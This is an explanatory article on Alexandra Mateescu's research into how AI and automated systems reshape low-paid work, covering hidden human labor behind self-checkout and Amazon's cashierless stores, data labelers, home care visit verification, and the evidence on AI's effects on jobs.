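# Alexandra Mateescu on AI, Harm to Workers and Hidden Human Work

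## Who is Alexandra Mateescu, and how does she study AI?

Alexandra Mateescu is an anthropologist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automated systems change people's jobs, mostly low-paid ones such as home care and supermarket checkout. She works at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute in New York, and mainly writes reports for a general audience, many with co-authors.

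Her central argument is that AI harms workers largely through the decisions that employers and public agencies make about it, including how closely they use it to watch people and who has to cope when it fails. The people who cope often get no credit or extra pay, and because their work is hidden, the system looks more capable than it is. In an April 2026 interview, the Siegel Family Endowment's *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers’ Experience of Technology, Worker Power, and Finding Hope*, she also says that tools of surveillance and control often arrive first in jobs that society undervalues and then spread to other industries.

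### Career

Mateescu earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology from the University of Chicago and then, in 2013, a master's. Her early interests included museums and collective memory. The job market was poor when she graduated, and she worked as a cashier, a nanny, a call center worker and a tutor. She told the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation where she is a research fellow, that her subject is therefore not separate from her life: "I was a worker—and I still am a worker." Cashiers and paid carers were later among the groups she studied most closely.

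Mateescu joined Data & Society as a research assistant in the mid-2010s, when companies such as Uber and Lyft were promising drivers that they could be their own bosses. She and several colleagues thought the promise was false, and she says wanting to contest it was a major reason they formed Labor Futures, the institute's program on technology and work. Most research on gig work at the time was about ride-hail drivers, who were mainly men, so she and Julia Ticona studied the platforms women used to find care and domestic work.

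Labor Futures has an openly political aim. On its *Labor Futures* page, Data & Society says that AI "must be addressed as a labor issue" and that workers should take part in decisions on AI policy. Mateescu runs workshops with unions and worker groups, and since 2018 she has produced a biweekly newsletter on labor and technology. In 2021 she and Virginia Eubanks guest-edited eight articles on automation and care for *The Guardian*, according to her Data & Society staff biography, *Alexandra Mateescu*.

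Mateescu wrote three of her main publications alone. *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021) is about systems that log the time and place of home care visits paid for by Medicaid, the US public health program for people with low incomes. *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) is about how employers turn what workers do, say, know or look like into data. *Working against the Clock* (2024) is a journal article on home care monitoring. She co-wrote *Beyond Disruption* (2018), a Data & Society report on ride-hail, care and cleaning platform workers, with Julia Ticona and Alex Rosenblat. In 2019 she published *AI in Context* with Madeleine Clare Elish and two explainers with Aiha Nguyen, one on workplace surveillance and one on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. She later co-wrote *Generative AI and Labor* (2024), with Nguyen as first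 author; *Fashion's Data Doubles* (2025), with Zoë West and Sanjay Pinto; and *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026), with Nguyen and Pinto.

### Method

Mateescu mainly interviews people. Where she can, she also watches them work, and she reads documents and press coverage about the technology. For *AI in Context*, Mateescu and Elish conducted 15 interviews and observed for about ten hours in the winter and spring of 2018. They visited a farm machinery show in Louisville, Kentucky, and supermarkets in Los Angeles, and read trade publications, general news and academic studies. For the home care report, Mateescu interviewed twenty workers and service recipients, as well as advocates and activists. The fashion study draws on interviews with 21 models.

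For the 2026 primer, Mateescu and colleagues instead held 15 interviews with 21 experts, among them labor leaders, policy specialists and researchers, then tested their framework on a working group in October 2025. This let them look across many industries at once. But most of what they heard about what happens in workplaces was secondhand, so the primer is weaker evidence on that point than the interviews with cashiers or home care workers.

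A researcher who works this way can find out how people experience a system and who does the extra work it creates. Such work rarely appears in job descriptions or company accounts. One cashier in Los Angeles repaired jammed cash dispensers because colleagues knew he had once fixed machinery for a living. Fieldwork can also show that researchers' expectations were wrong. Mateescu and Elish expected stores to blame self-checkout attendants for thefts on their shift, but found that retailers had mostly accepted such losses as inevitable.

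Letting workers choose what to bring up also matters, because they raise things that a study of the newest AI products would miss. Mateescu told the Siegel Family Endowment that workers often mention timekeeping software, an old and unglamorous technology that she links to wage theft in many industries. *AI@Work Labs* (2026), a research network's report published on the OECD's AI site, argues more generally that economic models and labor market projections are not enough, and that we also need studies of how people experience and negotiate AI in particular workplaces.

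Twenty interviews cannot establish how common or how large an effect is, and none of these samples is random. Mateescu and Elish call their sample of grocery workers small, and note that the farmers in their study represent only one part of a varied industry. Recruitment is another problem. The grocery workers belonged to a union, and Mateescu and Elish thank the staff of its Los Angeles local for their help. The fashion study was done in partnership with the Model Alliance, which campaigns for models' rights. People whom a researcher meets through such groups may have more grievances than their colleagues, or may just feel safer voicing them, and we can't tell which from the interviews alone.

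The fashion project did include some counting. The Model Alliance's *Current Research* reports a preliminary poll of more than 100 models and influencers, about one in five of whom said that someone had already asked them to submit to a body scan. The poll suggests that the practice extends beyond a handful of cases, but it is not an estimate for the whole industry.

Economists use payroll records, household surveys and job advertisements to measure the size of an effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the limits of these sources. The US government's household survey has a much smaller sample than the private payroll data, too small for fine comparisons among narrow age groups. Even a large dataset does not establish what caused a change. Iscenko and Millet, whose 2026 study Brookings discusses, found that job postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to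 AI, but that the fall began before the release of ChatGPT, which they think fits rising interest rates better than AI. Interviews can help identify causes, since a manager or a worker may know why a job disappeared, but they cannot measure how many jobs disappeared.

### The tradition behind her work

Historians and social scientists had been making related arguments for decades before Mateescu and Elish argued that machines advertised as labor-saving tend to create new labor, and the notes in their report name the ones it relies on. When Elish (2019), in *Data & Society AI in Context Report*, announced the study to a mailing list of scholars who research maintenance, Elish conceded that the two were "preaching to the choir."

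The oldest of the modern ones is the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*. Cowan showed that washing machines, stoves and other appliances made many chores lighter but saved American housewives little time. Standards of cleanliness rose, and work that servants, husbands and children had once shared fell to the housewife alone. Mateescu and Elish see the same pattern in automation generally, which is supposed to eliminate labor but leaves people with work that employers undervalue or do not pay for.

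They take the idea of infrastructure from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. In "The Ethnography of Infrastructure" (1999), Star observed that people notice a pipe, a cable or a filing system only when it breaks. What counts as infrastructure also depends on who is looking, since the plumbing that a householder ignores is the plumber's job. The link to computers comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied people struggling with a photocopier that had built-in instructions. Suchman argued that people improvise, using what they can see of the situation, rather than running through a plan as a program does. A machine can detect very little of the situation, so it depends on its users to compensate.

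Later writers applied the argument to online work. Lily Irani studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where clients send out small tasks, such as labeling a picture, through a software interface, calling on people much as a programmer calls on a piece of code. Irani argued that this lets a start-up present itself as a technology company when it is also, in effect, an employer of cheap labor. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, both then at Microsoft Research, made the related point in a 2017 article that companies pay people at computer screens to do many of the tasks advertised as the work of AI, answering queries as they come in. The Social Media Collective's *Just how artificial is Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) summarizes the article.

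Gray and Suri call the hidden, often outsourced work behind apparently automatic services **ghost work**. Nguyen and Mateescu apply the term to the global workforce that labels data and moderates content through layers of outsourcing firms. The writer Astra Taylor coined **fauxtomation** for automation that conceals the human labor it still needs. Taylor's essay "The Automation Charade" (2018) describes a restaurant customer who marveled that an app knew his order was ready, until the cashier explained that she had sent the message herself.

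Mateescu and Elish cite that story because one of them had made the same mistake. At a supermarket self-checkout, she put down a bunch of bananas, saw the right code appear, and admired the machine's vision software. The attendant laughed, because she had seen the bananas from her station and typed in the code herself. Mateescu and Elish build on this experience to develop their own term, **human infrastructure**, for the people without whom an automated system could not function as it appears to. The term covers more than ghost work, since it includes the attendant, who works in plain view and is on the store's payroll, and even the shoppers, who scan and bag for free. They admit that scholars may have overused "infrastructure" and that applying it to people is uncomfortable. They keep the word partly because of that discomfort, since they think successful automation does treat people as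 interchangeable parts.

Researchers have since asked the same questions about newer systems. Miller (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describes engineers whose humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. It finally succeeded, haltingly, and that success fills about one second of a demonstration video. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, studied data workers, the people who label, clean, check or produce the data used to train and correct AI systems. Posada interviewed 38 of them, most in Venezuela, and also analyzed web traffic and clients' labeling instructions. Such sources can be used to check what people say in interviews, and Mateescu's studies would be stronger with more of them.

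### Ethics, safety, governance and the labor approach

Three neighboring fields also deal with harm from AI. **AI ethics** is the study of which values should guide the people who build and use AI, such as privacy, consent and fairness. **AI safety** is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Safety researchers might test whether a model would help someone write malicious software or evade the people overseeing it. **AI governance** means the laws, standards, contracts and institutions through which people decide how AI may be built and used, and who is responsible for the results. The fields overlap. For example, an app that tracks a home care worker raises an ethical question about consent and a governance question about who may require it, though few safety researchers would consider it part of their field.

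Mateescu's work sits mostly between ethics and governance, but her questions differ from those of fairness research, the best-known branch of AI ethics. Fairness research often tests a model's outputs for bias. Under a New York City law on automated hiring tools, for example, an auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75.

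An audit like that can detect discrimination across thousands of decisions, which interviews could not do. But it doesn't cover whether applicants can refuse the tool, what happens to their data afterward, or how the recruiter's job has changed. These labor questions would remain even if the tool had a perfect ratio.

The fashion research shows how much the two approaches can differ. An Asian model told Mateescu and colleagues that she could predict the stereotyped face an image generator would produce if prompted for an "Asian model." A fairness researcher could measure that bias, and a developer could try to correct it. The models also complained about contracts they never saw, low pay for body scans, and images that brands reused without asking. Less biased images would fix none of these problems and might make matters worse. Nguyen and Mateescu warn that brands able to generate "diverse"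 images may hire fewer models of color. Those models could then lose work even if the images passed a test for representation.

Nguyen and Mateescu also point out that removing bias from datasets is a job people have to do, and that training a system to recognize abusive material requires people to read and label the abuse. They cite investigations in Kenya and Venezuela that found severe psychological harm among workers who did this labeling. Besides asking whether the finished model treats its users equally, as fairness researchers normally do, Nguyen and Mateescu ask how the work affected the people who made the model fairer and how much they earned.

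## What human work keeps AI systems running?

People do much of the work that automated systems appear to do, but the systems tend to get the credit. The shopper with the bananas credited the machine because she saw only the result on its screen. She learned of the attendant's part only because a later error brought the attendant over and they started talking, a conversation most shoppers never have.

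Mateescu and Elish think this mistake is typical of "smart" technology. Their human infrastructure includes people who change a machine's batteries or update its old code, and even people who mask their accents so that a smart speaker will understand them. The better people do this work, the less anyone notices it, and a manager who sees a machine running smoothly may conclude that it needs less help than it gets.

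Mateescu and Elish suggest talking about the **integration** of AI, which means fitting it into a particular workplace and its habits. The word makes people ask what they are integrating AI into, whereas companies usually talk of deploying AI, as if it came ready to run. Mateescu and Elish also look for **reconfiguration**, a change in the tasks, skills and conditions of a job that continues to exist, while others ask whether machines will replace workers.

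### Supermarket checkouts

Lisa, a cashier for 24 years, was overseeing self-checkout machines at a busy Ralphs supermarket in Los Angeles when the researchers visited. She hated working the side of the store with six machines rather than the side with four. Shoppers who got stuck tended to freeze and rarely asked for help, so she had to watch their body language and step in, often just to point out the "Credit" button. Other customers gathered at her station with questions, but she could not leave it or look away for long.

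A sales manager said the store wanted its most experienced cashiers in this job, since an inattentive attendant would let people walk out with goods they had not scanned. Some workers had also taught themselves to make mechanical and software repairs, because the machines often broke down and managers were reluctant to call a technician. These repairs were not in anyone's job description and brought no extra pay, though the workers presumably did them during their normal shifts.

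Senior managers typically set each store a quota for the share of shoppers using self-checkout. One store was trying to reach 30%, and workers complained that the target kept rising. Older customers were hard to persuade and often slowed the line when they tried the machines. Some cashiers believed that managers understaffed the regular lanes on purpose so that long lines would push shoppers to self-checkout. A store manager said that self-checkout simply freed people for other work in the store. Both accounts have fewer people working at the staffed lanes, and interviews can't settle which is right, though staffing records might.

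Newer systems extend the attendant's job to the whole store. At a supermarket owned by Kroger, shoppers could scan goods in the aisles with a phone or a handheld device. When a scan failed, the screen displayed a message that help was on the way. An employee then had to find the shopper from an imprecise GPS signal, and the shopper had often wandered off by then.

Mateescu and Elish did not measure anyone's hours or pay, so self-checkout could still save more labor than these new tasks require. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a later study of frontline retail work, makes the stronger claim that technologies such as self-checkout fail to reduce stores' reliance on people and only create new forms of work. It treats self-checkout as an example of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technology," which lowers demand for labor without much gain in productivity or benefit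 to consumers. These two ideas conflict slightly. If self-checkout lowers demand for labor, stores must rely somewhat less on their own staff, perhaps because shoppers now do the scanning.

Self-checkout attendants do not seem to be a temporary measure. Kroger introduced the first self-checkout machines in Atlanta in 1986, according to The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, and 32 years later Mateescu and Elish found a store assigning its best cashiers to them.

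Self-checkout machines do not use machine learning, so cashiers' experience with them applies to modern AI only by analogy. Mateescu and Elish admit that self-checkout relies on older digital technology, but they define AI loosely, as any computer system that does a task a person has done or might do.

In *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs*, Brown describes a study by Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that predicts which patients are at risk of sepsis. Elish says the system dramatically improved patients' care. But nurses had to work out how to pass its risk scores to doctors and fit them into the emergency department's routines. The developers had not foreseen these tasks, which Elish calls "repair work." The hospital let the nurses improvise, and their methods proved essential, so hidden work of this kind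 need not harm the people who do it.

### Farms

The farmers in *AI in Context* mostly grew crops such as corn and soybeans on family-owned land. Companies were selling them precision agriculture, which uses data from sensors, satellites and machinery to decide, for instance, how much fertilizer each part of a field needs. For this to work, the farmers first had to calibrate the sensors to local conditions. Some also needed better internet access, and others might have to rearrange fields to suit new machines, or move barns and silos so that sensors could get good readings.

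Farmers also had to change how they kept records. A crop consultant explained that most had never tracked profit and loss for each field, as a manufacturer would for each factory, so they could not tell whether a tool was paying for itself. Even with good records, this was hard to judge because a farmer gets roughly one trial a year and the weather changes between trials. Mateescu and Elish conclude that these tools raise efficiency per acre more than they save labor. An Indiana farmer said he would rather be out in the fields, but his time was now worth more in front of the computer.

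Still, farmers could ignore the data software that came installed on most John Deere equipment, and some left the data on the machine unused. A farmer who runs the business decides what to buy and keeps any profit, whereas a cashier has no say over the machines and the store keeps whatever they save. Lisa could not switch off two of her six machines, and her colleagues could not refuse the 30% target.

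Farmers' choice about whether to adopt the technology was limited. A large farm can earn a substantial sum from a 0.25% rise in yield, while a small farm may never recover the cost of the equipment. Small farms that don't buy it may then find it harder to compete. Still, the comparison suggests that the harm depends less on how much extra work a technology creates than on whether the people doing that work had any choice.

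### The people behind generative AI

In their 2024 primer, Nguyen and Mateescu extend the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Data workers prepare the training material and also judge the model's answers. The developer uses these judgments to train the model to give better answers and fewer false or offensive ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

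Labeling abusive material helps make models safer, because software can learn from the labeled examples to flag similar text. OpenAI used Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose workers reviewed and labeled a great deal of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse material. Their work reduces how much of this material users see.

Nguyen and Mateescu also describe low wages, wage theft, insecure jobs and employers who obstruct unions. Some companies ask workers for more than labeling. Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, required contract workers to hand over datasets from their daily business operations, which it used to train products for small businesses. Other workers have had to record their voices or upload personal photographs. Brown reports that Saiph Savage, who directs a research lab at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, told a conference that such workers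 often earn less than the minimum wage.

Most of this evidence comes from journalists' investigations, academic interviews and workers' accounts. It is strong evidence that serious abuses have happened, and similar accounts from several continents make it unlikely that Sama was the only bad employer. But it does not show what share of data workers face such conditions. It also stops in 2024, and the work may have changed since. Posada's 2026 interviews are newer, but most come from a single country.

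People who use AI in their jobs can end up repairing its output. Nguyen and Mateescu report that copywriters hired to "re-humanize" clumsy AI text do much the same work as before, but clients pay them less on the grounds that they now contribute less. The shopper's mistake about the bananas cost the attendant nothing, but when clients make the same mistake about a piece of writing, the writer loses money. A journalist in an industry survey compared AI to self-checkout, because staff had to do editing and proofreading that would once have gone to paid freelancers.

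Sometimes the worker pretends to be the machine. The writer Laura Preston worked on a team of operators behind Brenda, a chatbot that answered questions about property. She steered the replies without letting customers notice a change of speaker, and she thought of the messages as small collaborations. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and a similar one might now work without an operator. This weakens the use of such cases to argue that AI will always depend on people. Mateescu and Elish answer that even temporary arrangements affect the workers who live through them.

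### Amazon's cashierless stores

The most disputed example in the 2024 primer is Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for letting shoppers leave a store without paying at a till. Cameras and sensors record what they take, and Amazon charges them afterward. Nguyen and Mateescu write that Amazon discontinued the system, and that critics attacked the company for hiding its reliance on nearly 1,000 workers in India, who reviewed most of the transactions.

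*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that more than 1,000 remote employees labeled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. The site also reported about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, when Amazon had been aiming for between 20 and 50.

Amazon called the reports "erroneous," according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. The company said its staff labeled shopping data to improve the software but did not watch live video to produce receipts. Entrepreneur reported that a spokesperson, Nathan Strauss, also said employees looked into "a small minority" of visits, where the system could not work out what a shopper had taken.

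The two sides disagree less than it seems. Amazon does not deny that people labeled video or checked some purchases. It denies that they watched live and disputes how often they had to step in, but it gives no figure beyond "a small minority". The figure of 700 dates from 2022, and if some sales needed several reviews, people may have checked fewer than 70% of them. The figure therefore doesn't prove that workers reviewed most transactions, and Nguyen and Mateescu should have included Amazon's reply alongside the accusation. Amazon scaled back its own use of the system but continued to license the technology to other retailers.

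The remaining facts are still useful to Mateescu's argument. Amazon said in its defense that most AI systems improve through this kind of labeling, as Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports* also records. That is close to what she and her co-authors have been saying. But labeling video to train a system is different from standing in for a cashier, and a company may need less labeling per sale as the software improves.

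In 2019, Mateescu and Elish wrote about Amazon's first such store, describing its cameras, sensors and a small staff who stocked shelves and prepared food. They did not mention remote reviewers, which suggests that hidden workers are hard to find from inside the store, even for researchers looking for them.

### Does AI change jobs more than it replaces them?

Mateescu and Elish noted that the number of cashiers in the United States had risen despite self-checkout. They compared this to cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers each branch needed but let banks open more branches, so the total number of tellers grew. Nguyen and Mateescu say more generally that automation "rarely replaces human workers outright." Economists have since tested this idea on generative AI with far larger samples.

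The best support comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accounting, customer support and software development. The researchers linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared how chatbot users and similar non-users had fared since ChatGPT's release. They detected no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out any larger than 2%.

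Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the technology, about 8% said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of it. Where employers did promote it, the figure was about 17%. Some of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output or fitting it into existing routines, so these figures may be the nearest thing to a count of the hidden work that Mateescu describes. Most users were not doing such work, though, and they also reported benefits, including time savings. The records end in December 2024, and AI has advanced a long way since.

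The strongest evidence on the other side concerns young people in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of the tasks AI could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 at the start. They employ 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier.

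Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment among young workers has fallen short mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, with little change in how many leave. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist workers.

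Mateescu's method can miss this pattern. A researcher who visits a workplace can ask the people there how their jobs have changed, but won't meet the young people whom the employer would have hired a few years earlier. Workplace interviews will therefore tend to find that jobs are being reconfigured, even when employers are also replacing people. Nguyen and Mateescu did see part of the problem. They noted that job cuts linked to generative AI had often fallen on junior staff, and that some law firms were eliminating the paralegal and administrative jobs in which people learn the profession.

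AI may not have caused the shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures are descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes rates a less convincing explanation.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career jobs in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. The cause may lie elsewhere, or comparing adopters with non-adopters may miss part of AI's effect. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon, or because a rival that already uses it has taken some of its business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both kinds of problem with studies of this design, and the Danish data do not rule them out.

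Studies from other countries don't resolve the dispute. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain. Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader slowdown. The Canadian finding only weakly supports Mateescu's view, because not finding large job losses doesn't show that employers are reorganizing the work instead.

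Call centers may be the clearest case of a shrinking occupation. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Employment fell year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter in data going back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. The timing does not prove that chatbots caused it, but a general downturn is an unlikely explanation because call center employment in middle-income countries has stalled or shrunk while other office work has continued to grow.

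A 5.3% fall is still modest, and it has not happened in every country. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. Both reports can be right, because that figure covers information technology and other business services as well as call centers.

Revelio Labs also found that only 10.8% of call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

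## How do monitoring and workplace adoption of AI harm workers?

Employers can make a job worse without eliminating it, for instance by tracking workers more closely or tying their pay to an unreliable app. Mateescu says employers tend to try tools of control first on workers whom society undervalues, then use them more widely. She also says crude tools can affect workers as much as advanced ones.

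Her main example of this spread is gig work. She told the Siegel Family Endowment that companies such as Uber, DoorDash and Amazon have spent about 15 years refining algorithms that set pay and steer workers, and that many employers now treat the gig economy as a template. Her research with Julia Ticona on care platforms examined the particular insecurity women face in such work.

Monitoring now reaches well beyond gig work. Fox and co-authors (2024) analyzed Reddit posts and interviewed workers in a range of sectors, many of whom did not know how their employers used the data. Some had found technical ways to evade the software. This is consistent with Mateescu's claim but does not show where the tools began. Testing that would require finding out when the same tool arrived in several occupations. Generative AI may be an exception, since companies have aimed much of it at office and professional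 work.

### Electronic visit verification

Home care provides the best evidence that simple tools can do serious harm. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, states must use electronic visit verification (EVV) for personal care that Medicaid pays for, such as help with dressing, bathing and eating, or lose some federal funding. The system must record the service, recipient, provider, date, location, and start and end times of each visit. The mandate covers care for an estimated 4.8 million people.

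Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, describe how workers check in and out of a visit. On arrival, the worker calls an approved number from a registered phone, or opens an app, and enters an ID number. Some systems ask for the client's number too. The worker then presses 1 to log in. At the end of the shift, the worker repeats these steps, presses 2 to log out, and enters a code for the type of service. In some cases the client must also sign or speak to confirm the visit. Some versions check the worker's location by GPS, though the law does not require it.

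EVV doesn't have to involve AI. Illinois preferred workers to check in by landline. Some versions use voice recognition, which might count as AI, but a telephone keypad and a database are enough.

The law required a "minimally" burdensome system. In her 2021 report, based on interviews with twenty workers and care recipients, Mateescu found that state policies and the software's design had added far more intrusive features than the law required. She argues that the people who introduced EVV poorly understood how home care works.

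Shestack's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* retells one case from the report. Rafaela was the registered carer for her mother, Ana, and was also raising two young children. Some days she could only manage by bringing Ana to her own house, and the app flagged those visits for being at the wrong address. A more accurate app would still have flagged them, because Rafaela really was somewhere else.

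Some states flag every location outside the client's home, while others let people get places approved in advance. This works only if the day goes as planned. People Miller and colleagues interviewed said approval could take a long time, and some feared officials would turn them down if they asked for too many places.

Tracking where a worker goes with a client also tracks the client. Mateescu describes "ambient criminalization," in which people organized their days around proving they were not cheating. Shestack cites a 2020 survey in which care recipients reported going out less because they feared breaking the location rules.

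Miller and colleagues interviewed a different group, 12 care recipients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, and heard similar complaints. Clients who needed the bathroom when a worker arrived sometimes had to wait for the worker to log in. One worker's device clocked her out two or three minutes late, so she had to correct the times on a website. Another would log out on time and then go back to finish her work. Shestack writes that when a worker forgets to check in, or the app fails, the worker does not get paid for the unrecorded time and has to sort out the problem. Self-checkout attendants also cover for faulty machines, but their wages do not depend on doing so.

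The government had good reasons to want better records. Care takes place in private homes, usually with no supervisor present, and false times are easy to write on paper. Miller and colleagues report that federal inspectors opened more than 200 investigations into fraud and patient harm or neglect in personal care between late 2012 and 2016. Some of their interviewees thought EVV gave workers a reason to turn up on time, which mattered most to older clients with cognitive limitations who could not keep track themselves. When it worked, EVV also produced more accurate records than paper timesheets.

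However, the expected savings were small. The Congressional Budget Office projected $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people affected. That is less than one hour's pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so an unpaid hour a year spent correcting records could outweigh it. Actual savings could be larger if EVV stopped major frauds. Wachira and Kiriama (2026), in *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, cite a case in which the co-owner of a Massachusetts agency took at least $100 million from the state's Medicaid program over four years by billing for services nobody provided.

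It is doubtful that EVV would stop such a fraud. Wachira and Kiriama analyzed 15,172 visits recorded by another Massachusetts agency between January and May 2026, before the state began enforcing the rules through billing. The system raised a GPS flag on 83.6% of them, so the flags can't do much to separate fraud from ordinary care. Some records do look suspicious. One employee logged 1,441 visits, about 90% of them at exactly eight minutes. The researchers also treat journeys at impossible speeds as proof that someone fabricated locations. But they found that staff often entered a week's visits in bulk on Fridays, which might produce the same pattern without any fake visits.

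Two software vendors said that an agency can change a visit's status from flagged to verified before sending the record to the state. Agencies need some way to fix honest mistakes, but a dishonest owner could use it to hide invented visits. Electronic visit verification (EVV) may therefore be better at catching an aide who leaves early than an owner who bills for care that never happened.

This covers only one agency, and there seems to be no national evaluation to compare it with. In May 2026, the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) still listed among the industry's priorities an official report on whether the policy had saved any money. The association represents providers who want looser rules, but its request suggests that they still had no answer nearly ten years after the law passed. The evidence of harm is also limited, because it comes mainly from forty interviews across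 two studies. These are enough to show what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Turning workers into data

Mateescu's 2023 report treats monitoring as one part of **worker datafication**, which means turning workers and their work into data. Employers gather this data through wearable devices, apps, office software and even paper forms that workers fill in themselves. Mateescu points out that employers then draw broad and sometimes speculative inferences from it, such as how a worker will behave. A prediction that a worker will soon quit is much harder to dispute than a wrong clock-out time, which the worker can challenge by showing when the shift ended.

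In call centers, companies can use data collected from workers to instruct them. A good operator knows how to calm an angry customer but may be unable to explain how. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Nguyen and Mateescu explain that a generative AI model can pick up the operator's phrasing from transcripts of recorded calls. Companies use such conversations to train chatbots, including ones that tell operators what to say. Operators may then follow a script derived from their own best calls, while each new call supplies more training data. They often receive nothing for this data, and a later version of the chatbot may take the calls itself.

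The same loop could help a new operator, who benefits from colleagues' experience from the first day. Some economists think generative AI will narrow the gap between novices and experts in this way. Mateescu and colleagues reply in the 2026 primer that earlier technologies that were supposed to "democratize" work often led to more competition with few clear winners. Both could be right, because the novice can improve while the experienced operator loses bargaining power as her skill becomes less scarce.

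An on-screen prompt is a form of help if the operator can ignore it, but it becomes **algorithmic management** when the employer scores operators on whether they follow it. As Mateescu told the Siegel Family Endowment, "An algorithmic assistant can very easily also be your algorithmic boss." For Nguyen and Mateescu, whether a tool assists a worker or automates the work depends on who controls it and who can choose whether to use it.

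Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto expect algorithmic management to go further as personnel departments acquire AI agents that can change someone's pay, reassign them or fire them. Workers may then struggle to find out who made a decision or how to appeal. The three say Amazon's largely automated personnel system already blocks workers from raising grievances, and that the company used the system against the union during the first union election at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama.

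### Fashion models' digital likenesses

In March 2025 the clothing chain H&M announced AI replicas of real fashion models, and promoted them as a way for a model to be in New York and Tokyo on the same day. Mateescu, Zoë West and Sanjay Pinto studied such replicas and found that a brand can use a single booking to collect photographs, measurements or a body scan, then generate new images without hiring or paying the model again.

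Fashion photographs have long been retouched, but the new tools can change a picture so much that models wonder when it stops counting as their own likeness. Agencies don't always protect them well. An agency may accept a low-paid scanning job to meet a short-term target, even though replicas could eventually reduce its bookings. Some models felt pressure to sign away the rights to their likeness permanently, and one said that speaking up led to less work. Others found that people had used cheap editing tools to turn their photographs into nudes.

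One of the 21 models benefited from her avatar. She had a contract with a high-profile agency and an agent who was a trusted friend, and the avatar brought her work with major brands. Her case supports Mateescu's view that much of the harm comes from the terms on which companies use a technology. It also shows how unusual good terms are, since hers depended partly on her friendship with her agent.

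Good terms for one model do not protect other workers. If a model's avatar does a job in Tokyo, a model there may lose a booking, and so may the photographer and make-up artist. New York has required written consent for replicas since June 2025, according to the Model Alliance, but only the person whose likeness a company wants to copy can give or refuse it.

### Four ways that AI takes hold in workplaces

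In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, Mateescu and colleagues try to explain why similar problems appear in such different jobs. They describe four "trajectories," or ways that employers and other institutions justify AI and build it into work.

They call the first "weaponized efficiency". Employers decide what counts as efficient, then use that measure to demand more from workers. Amazon, for example, simulates its warehouses with artificial data and uses the simulations to design jobs and set performance targets. A worker who misses a target would have trouble showing that the simulation was unrealistic. Efficiency gains can also cancel out. Health insurers have used generative AI to deny claims faster, and hospitals have used it to write appeals against the denials. Insurers and hospitals may both process more paperwork per employee without any patient getting more care.

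Institutional capture starts with a shortage of staff or money, which a technology company offers to fill. Sometimes a government caused the shortage. A recent US law makes many Medicaid recipients prove periodically that they are working, so public employees must process millions of verifications, and state agencies are trying to use AI to cope. An agency that relies on a company's system may find it hard to stop using it. Jobs can disappear even if the technology does not work. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom has observed that in the 2010s colleges cut staff on the promise that online courses would replace professors. The courses became less popular, but the colleges never restored the jobs.

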